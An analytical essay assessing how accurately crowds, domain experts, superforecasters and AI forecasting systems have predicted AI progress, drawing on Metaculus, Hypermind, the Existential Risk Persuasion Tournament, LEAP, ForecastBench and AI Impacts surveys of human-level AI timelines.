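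### Revenue and risk levels

The revenue forecast was the most striking failure, because even this enthusiastic crowd expected only about half of what the companies earned. Few respondents seem to have misread the question in the way Cotra thought she might have. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant revenue for the whole year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. The outdated starting figure explains more of the miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the better starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. That is still $11 billion too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

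Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models (low, medium, high or critical). They gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise in the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category.

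The Brier score of these three median forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. But if the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right and the questions independent, all three rises would still have happened about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence against the crowd. OpenAI also sets the levels, so a forecast about them is partly a forecast about how cautious the company will be. The miss on weapons, though, seems to include a real error about capabilities. Many respondents doubted that AI could help experts devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered meaningful help to people with basic training, which respondents did not expect either.

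People with short and long AI timelines scored about the same on the benchmarks. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast faster progress. Their mean score was −0.01, compared with 0.06 for everyone else (higher is better). This gap is tiny, since individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

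### The 2026 edition

The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift. The survey closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Nobody can fully score the crowd's forecasts until the year ends, and at least one question may be hard to settle even then.

That question asks how quickly METR's 50% time horizon is doubling. In the matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders using play money gave a doubling time below four and a half months about a 70% chance early in the year. The answer comes from a line fitted through all the record-setting models of the preceding twelve months, so one lucky result affects it less than it would a question about the year's highest score. One trader calculated that the answer would be 3.7 months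 if METR published nothing after its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. But the line depends on reliable measurements of the longest time horizons, and METR has too few long tasks to provide them.

### What earlier crowds got right and wrong

In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon examined how accurate the Metaculus crowd had been on AI questions. He took each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. Open Philanthropy (2023) summarises this as weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred.

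On Dillon's 16 numerical questions, the crowd erred differently, by being too sure of its numbers in both directions. Eight answers came out on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side, so there was no sign of bias. But only two fell within the middle half of the crowd's forecast distribution, where about eight should have.

In 2023 an outside analyst calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for a subset of Metaculus's AI questions and called the crowd's performance "near chance". Metaculus replied with a study of all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, on which the crowd scored 0.207. Relative to forecasting 50% every time, that is a skill score of about 0.17. Metaculus's second published aggregate, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182, for a skill score of about 0.27.

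Metaculus then estimated how well a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done by simulating the 64 questions many times, with the crowd's average forecast as the probability that each would resolve yes. Nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than the crowd's 0.207, so hard questions alone could explain its result.

This is good evidence that the crowd wasn't just guessing, but it doesn't show that the crowd was well calibrated, because a crowd with moderately bad calibration could pass the same test. The 50% baseline is also weak for questions about whether something new will happen soon, because most such things don't. In Dillon's sample, a forecast of 27% on all 41 questions would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the 0.203 he reports for the crowd. Nobody could have known the 27% in advance, but a sceptic who guessed 30% on every question would have done almost as well.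 Metaculus was also judging its own product, and a reader who asked for the code to reproduce the analysis learned that it was mixed up with a larger project.

The crowd looked better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. Its average continuous ranked probability score, on which lower is better, was 0.096. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172, so the skill score is about 0.44. An even spread is easy to beat, because question writers usually leave plenty of room at both ends of the range. The second aggregate did slightly worse than the plain one on these questions, at 0.103. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that making its forecasts more extreme had made the errors worse.

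### Different errors on different subjects

Neither of these studies provides much evidence on whether the crowd's errors depend on the subject. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy, and 69 of them could be scored by June 2023. Javier Prieto, in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, checked where each true value fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of the answers should fall in the lowest tenth of its distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on.

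Over all 69 questions, the answers were spread across the crowd's forecast ranges about as evenly as good calibration requires, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

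Prieto is rightly cautious about concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while the rest of the world follows slowly. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. And most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

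The crowd's accuracy in this tournament was also poor by the site's own standards. Its average log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about quantities. On this version of the score, higher is better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers gets 0. The crowd beat the even spread on only about 70% of the questions, but a Metaculus employee pointed out that even a perfect forecast doesn't always do so. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread over the eleven possible totals only two times in three, because an unlikely total comes up the rest of the time. The low average score is better evidence that the forecasts were weak or the questions hard.

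Time to resolution and crowd size apparently didn't affect accuracy. Questions that resolved about two years after they closed had scores similar to those that resolved within a year, and larger crowds did no better than smaller ones, although every question had at least 25 forecasters.

### The MATH forecast that missed by 38 points

The best-known failure of a crowd on AI comes from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts there of the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. Another tested whether systems could recognize actions in videos, and the fourth tested whether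 they could recognize images altered to fool them.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results. The crowd expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images.

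The MATH record came out on the day of the deadline. Had it appeared a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have looked slightly too high. Even so, the forecast was poor, because the crowd had given almost no probability to a score that a single paper then reached. But we shouldn't treat the 38-point gap as a measure of how biased the crowd was, since it came from one sudden jump that happened to fall just inside the deadline.

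Hypermind's software also contributed to the errors, because it limited how widely people could spread their probability on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a wider limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without a limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

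A year later, the crowds had partly adjusted. The best MATH score reached 69.6% in June 2023, within Hypermind's expected range. But Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that Hypermind missed badly on MMLU for a second time. Its median forecast in mid-2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems should already give 74.2%. The Metaculus crowd did well on both scores. A separate tournament of experts and superforecasters in 2022 produced lower forecasts than Metaculus later did. A crowd's record on AI therefore depends on which crowd is forecasting, what its members know, and even what software they use.

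### How much data does a verdict need?

Suppose a crowd gives ten events a 70% chance each. If it is right, we expect seven of them to happen, but the actual share will vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}}\approx0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points. Five successes out of ten, or nine, would be unremarkable. To distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, we'd want a standard error of about 5 points, which takes some 84 events, all with the same stated probability. None of the collections described here comes near that.

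The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, and AI questions aren't. A new training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and computer use within months. The release of o3 changed the outlook on several of the survey's benchmarks at once. If a crowd misjudges the general pace of progress, many of its forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and counting each as a separate failure exaggerates the evidence against the crowd.

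We can estimate by how much. If $n$ outcomes each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent outcomes would give $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent questions would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

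With 64 questions and a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the effective number of questions is $64/7.3$, or about nine. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is ten here. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. A correlation of 0.02 would give about 28 effective questions.

If Dillon's 41 questions were independent and the crowd's median forecasts were right, 11 or fewer developments would happen only about 2.5% of the time, which looks like decent evidence of bias. But Dillon warned that the questions were probably related. A correlation of 0.1 between questions would make the variance of the total five times as large and, by a rough calculation, raise the chance to about one in six. Metaculus's simulation also treated its 64 questions as independent. If it had allowed for correlation,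 the simulated scores would probably have varied more, and the real score would have been even weaker evidence about calibration.

A large number of forecasters doesn't solve this. In the 2025 survey, respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 906 valid ranges, 77% contained it, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than the sample size suggests, because all the ranges concern the same seven outcomes. The share was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 58% on revenue. If revenue had grown a little less, many more ranges would have been right without anyone forecasting better.

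Spreading the questions over time helps much more. Suppose 64 questions are split into eight groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. If the groups come from periods far enough apart to be independent, each is worth about 4.7 independent questions, and the whole set is worth about 38 instead of nine. A survey repeated every year therefore gives more evidence than its small number of questions suggests, as long as the organisers keep asking about similar things.

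### Do the errors run in one direction?

| Subject | Metaculus tournament, resolved by mid-2023 | Hypermind, June 2022 | AI Digest survey, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of capability | Forecasts too low | Too low on all three | Two too low, two about right, one too high |
| Resistance to altered images | – | Somewhat too high | – |
| Computing power | Too high | – | – |
| Number of research papers | Too high | – | – |
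| Economic measures | Slightly too high, perhaps by chance | – | Much too low |
| Public concern | – | – | Much too high |

The clearest pattern is that crowds used to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, and that the error had shrunk by 2025. Forecasters may have learned from the surprise on MATH, or the 2025 respondents may have been more optimistic about AI to begin with. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody asked the same people the same kinds of questions in both periods.

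The economic results went in opposite directions, but the questions were about different things. A company's market value already reflects what investors expect, so it can fall even while AI improves. The revenue of three young AI companies depends much more directly on how many people pay for their products. The AI Futures Project notes that *AI 2027*, which overall predicted faster progress than occurred, came close on OpenAI's revenue, forecasting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. *AI 2027* had the advantage of being published in April 2025, about four months after the survey opened, but its accuracy on revenue still suggests that the crowd's error was avoidable.

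The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by several groups with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that nearly everyone, including himself, expected AI to move too slowly. The author and technology writer Ramez Naam takes almost the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

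Both could be right, because a forecast of benchmark scores can be too low while the common interpretation of those scores is too generous. Naam disputes *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart, so his argument isn't directly about crowds. The 2025 survey had no question on how long a task AI could finish inside a real company, so its respondents have no record on the point he disputes. Their record on other questions is evidence against applying a single correction to all crowd forecasts. Assuming that everything would move faster than the crowd expected would have improved forecasts of revenue and Cybench, but worsened those of SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

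## Do experts, skilled generalists or AI systems predict AI progress best?

Most of the crowds described above were open to anyone, so we can't learn much from them about whether AI knowledge or general forecasting skill helps more. A 2022 tournament compared the two more directly. Both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. AI systems have since caught up with superforecasters on general questions, but there is little sign yet that they are better at predicting AI progress.

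### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a 172-question tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because the institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

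By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
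| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave the outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the experts' probabilities were still low. The Olympiad result badly surprised both groups.

The gap fits what the participants expected of AI more generally. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI experts tended to give somewhat earlier dates than other participants for AI reaching particular capabilities. One participant later recalled that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress was hype, of the kind that had led to disappointment before. This view was understandable in 2022, because superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened in the past, and several earlier waves of enthusiasm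 about AI had failed.

### Why the experts did not win overall

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. This difference was not statistically significant.

A rough calculation shows how the experts could lead clearly on AI without leading overall. Suppose we apply the log score to the four outcomes in the table, as if each were a yes-or-no question. The experts average −1.55 and the superforecasters −2.60, which gives the experts a total lead of about 4.2. To cancel it over the other 34 questions, the superforecasters would need to lead by only 0.12 on each. A forecaster gains that much by saying 90% instead of 80% about something that happens. (The institute reports accuracy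 in standard deviations, so these are not its own scores.)

Green technology was one subject on which the superforecasters came closer than the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

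In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. There are two possible explanations for the AI result. The experts may have understood something about language models that the generalists missed, or specialists may generally be optimistic about technology in their own field, and that optimism happened to be right about AI. The tournament can't separate these explanations very well, because the four AI outcomes are closely related and provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

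### Pooling helped more than choosing the right group

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. For a general question, asking several competent people therefore matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. They do need to be competent, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

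Pooling has a limit that matters for AI. Suppose $n$ forecasters share an error $b$, and each also makes an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more forecasts reduces the error from individual differences but not the error that forecasters share. If everyone underestimates AI progress, the average forecast will be too low however many people contribute. The median has much the same problem.

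Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The median forecasts did slightly better than "no change", though the evidence is weak, and did not beat the trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple baselines predict well.

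AI benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate, because the forecast depends on which trend one extends. The best MATH score jumped at the end of June 2022, during the tournament. A straight line from the previous year's score through the new one reaches 100% about a year later. A line through two points is unreliable, and a longer history would have given a much flatter one. But the two-point line did point to very fast progress, which the superforecasters thought unlikely.

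The tournament's remaining questions will start to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. So far, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions has had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest on AI benchmarks suggests something similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that Steinhardt's forecasts, like the Metaculus crowd's, were among the best calibrated. In the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. This is some evidence that knowledge of the field helps, but Steinhardt is one expert, and he had chosen the benchmarks. The review also counts Hypermind's paid forecasters as superforecasters, a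 looser use of the term than the Good Judgment Project's. The Metaculus crowd also did well, though it was not restricted to experts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The forecasts in the tournament date from before ChatGPT, so they may be a poor guide to how the same kinds of people forecast now. The Forecasting Research Institute began a second project in the summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it, the project surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents it as a three-year project. (The institute later corrected its description of some early forecasts after readers objected.)

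The main advantage over a single tournament is that the same people answer repeatedly, so we can see how their views change instead of comparing one group in 2022 with a different one in 2025. The disadvantage is that most of the questions have not resolved yet, and the results below are individual cases the institute selected, not a complete scoring.

The first case is LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

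This error is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

With only 15 problems, luck also matters. An AI system with a true success rate of 14% would still solve five or more about 5% of the time. The benchmark's makers also change the problems regularly, and later sets may be harder. The forecast is still wrong, because the question resolves to the best score, which will be at least 33%. But the result is stronger evidence that the experts got this question wrong than that they misjudged AI's programming ability by five years.

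The second case uses METR's *80% time horizon*, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires an 80% success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members forecast the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

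On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast. At a doubling time of four months, about two more weeks of progress would take the record past the experts' median too, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of the year remained. The question has not resolved, but all three medians look too low.

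### Superforecasters have moved towards the experts

In the horizon forecasts, the superforecasters' median was slightly above the experts'. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030 and the public in 2037. This is a change from 2022, when superforecasters were the more sceptical group on AI benchmarks.

In the survey from late 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and when they disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. The most optimistic quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, nearly double the experts' median forecast.

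The panel also forecasts AI's social impact in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, but they suggest that the superforecasters of 2026 are not as sceptical as those of 2022, so it would be a mistake to apply the tournament's AI results directly to the 2026 group.

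### AI systems on ForecastBench

It is hard to test an AI system's forecasting on past events, because the system may have learned the answers in training or a web search may turn up a page from after the event. Telling the system to pretend that it doesn't know the answers has not worked well. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet, with a set of 1,000 questions that a program regularly renews.

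ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from templates and ask about figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. *Market questions* come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, including Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025 the best one tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Over the preceding year, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place, just behind the superforecasters, to 22nd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolates the trend to project that AI systems will match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

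In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters on the benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to turn them into a final answer. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

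"Parity" here means that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't establish that the systems are as good as superforecasters, and a modest real difference could easily have gone undetected. The institute added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

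LEAP had asked its members about this milestone. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems got close sooner than all three groups probably expected, though matching the baseline isn't the same as beating it. The superforecasters' median forecast was the closest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* shows from their written reasons that many of them also thought the milestone would mean less than it seemed to.

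### Are the AI systems as good as the superforecasters?

The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, and AI systems in 2026 answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts the scores for how hard the questions were. This is a bit like comparing two runners who never raced on the same course by using the results of others who have run on both. The comparison becomes less reliable over time, and the institute planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026.

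Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes several other objections. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest, but some of the objections are good. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Experiments in the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. However, the benchmark uses the median superforecaster forecast, so the human side already benefits from pooling, if not from discussion.

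A more serious problem is that the systems have access to the market's price on market questions and can copy it. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. An AI system can get an excellent score by copying, even if it has no forecasting skill.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench directly with market prices. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few hundred tests at the usual 5% level would let a dozen or more forecasters pass by luck. The two that came closest were one of Cassi AI's systems and the superforecasters' median. So the best AI system and the best human forecast were about equal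 on market questions, but a program that repeated the price would have done about as well.

Metaculus has made a cleaner comparison by paying a team of *Pros*, forecasters with excellent records on the site, to answer some of the questions in its tournaments for AI systems. It hides the Pros' answers so the systems can't copy them. The Pros beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The AI team's scores relative to the Pros were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the AI team typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did. The gap did not close during that year, although the −8.9 could have been due to chance.

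In May 2026 the Pros still led every individual AI system on Metaculus's running leaderboard. But the leaderboard uses language models with a standard set-up, which includes news but no elaborate method, and the best specialised systems were about nine months ahead of those models. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adjusted for this lead and estimated a score of about 31 for the best AI systems, against 36 for the Pros. At the recent rate of improvement, the systems would catch up in about six months. The nine-month figure was about nine months old by then, and people in the field thought the specialised systems' lead over standard models had grown.

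### The Metaculus Cup

Humans and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which lasts about four months. In the edition that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. Questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict new data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning system, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

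The result shows that good automated forecasting has become cheap. It is weaker evidence that AI systems forecast better than the best people, who may not enter. The Cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for longer and on more questions. An AI system can watch every question all day, while most people forecast on a few and forget about them. In the spring 2026 Cup, a standard AI system came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

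Specialised systems were already doing much better. Preseen, a start-up, came third in that spring Cup. The newsletter Telling the Future says that AI systems are now hard for skilled forecasters to beat, but it calls the Cup results "exhibition results" rather than results from stringent contests. Its writer works with Preseen and has a reason to promote these systems, which makes the caveat more credible.

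### Can AI systems forecast AI?

These contests mostly test short-range forecasts about the world in general. Someone may be good at predicting oil prices and elections but bad at predicting AI, as the superforecasters of 2022 showed. The same may be true of AI systems, and an overall score on ForecastBench or in the Cup would reveal little about how well they predict AI progress.

The nearest thing to separate evidence is discouraging, though it is commentary and not a scored study. After talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten reports that both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. Its example is a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. (The example presumably refers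 to OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, so it is only as good as that proof.)

A single 5% forecast can't show much. A long series of misses in the same direction would be more convincing, but some of the researchers think the misses between 2022 and 2026 might amount to one large error because they are correlated, and that forecasters won't necessarily repeat it.

Others think the usual forecasting method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters start with a historical rate and adjust it slightly for the present case, which protects them from exciting stories that turn out to be wrong. But one exciting story about AI, that larger models trained with more computing power become predictably more capable, has held up well for years. A forecaster who took it seriously in 2022 would have made better predictions than one who used the average of past technologies. We don't know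 whether this trend will continue, and a forecaster who relies on it has no protection if it stops.

AI systems may also make the same error as human forecasters. If a system stays close to market prices and the crowd underestimates AI progress, the system will underestimate it too. Its training data also ends months before it makes a forecast. That may do little harm on a question about elections in a stable country, but in AI the best results from a year ago are badly out of date. A system that searches the news can correct for this if it takes full account of how much has changed.

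The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that instructing the system to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix its forecasts. The system raises its numbers on every question about AI, without working out which developments would follow from faster progress.

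## How have expert dates for human-level AI held up?

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. The earliest dates have passed and were too early. Most later ones are still in the future, but we can see how the predictions have changed. In the longest-running survey, the date by which researchers give human-level AI a 50% chance moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. Neither fact proves that researchers are biased, because a reasonable person's date can also move.

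### Predictions since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster named one. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to use his judgement.

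The paper tested two popular suspicions about these forecasts. The data did not support one of them, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Among 55 predictions by people whose lifespan could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away has some support. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else, which they had expected because nobody gets quick feedback on such dates.

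The comparison between experts and non-experts apparently rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the dataset had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala agreed that they had probably used the wrong column.

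Armstrong then counted the predictions again by occupation. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. These differences don't show which group is more accurate, and people who choose to work on AGI probably thought it was near to begin with. The cluster also looks weaker than it did in the 2012 paper, because 36% of all predictions fell in this 16-year band, about the same share as that paper had found in a ten-year band.

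AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, also cleaned up the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that weren't about general AI, and adds some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Predictions from before 2000 looked about as far ahead as later ones, which fits the joke that the date keeps receding. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show much about whether it does.

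The oldest predictions failed most clearly. Six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, which is the dataset's median. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the probability of this would be $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. The seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988.

Public predictions are a biased sample of what researchers think, since people with something surprising to say are more likely to say it. AI Impacts compared the dataset with surveys of similar people and found the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Surveys are therefore a better way to judge the field, though they only cover the more recent period.

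### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times with nearly identical questions. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones.

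A separate question asks when all *occupations* will be fully automatable, which AI Impacts calls the full automation of labor. The table gives the year by which each achievement has a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
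| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The sample sizes are those in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2022 and 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts only published the December 2024 results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a difference of one year.)

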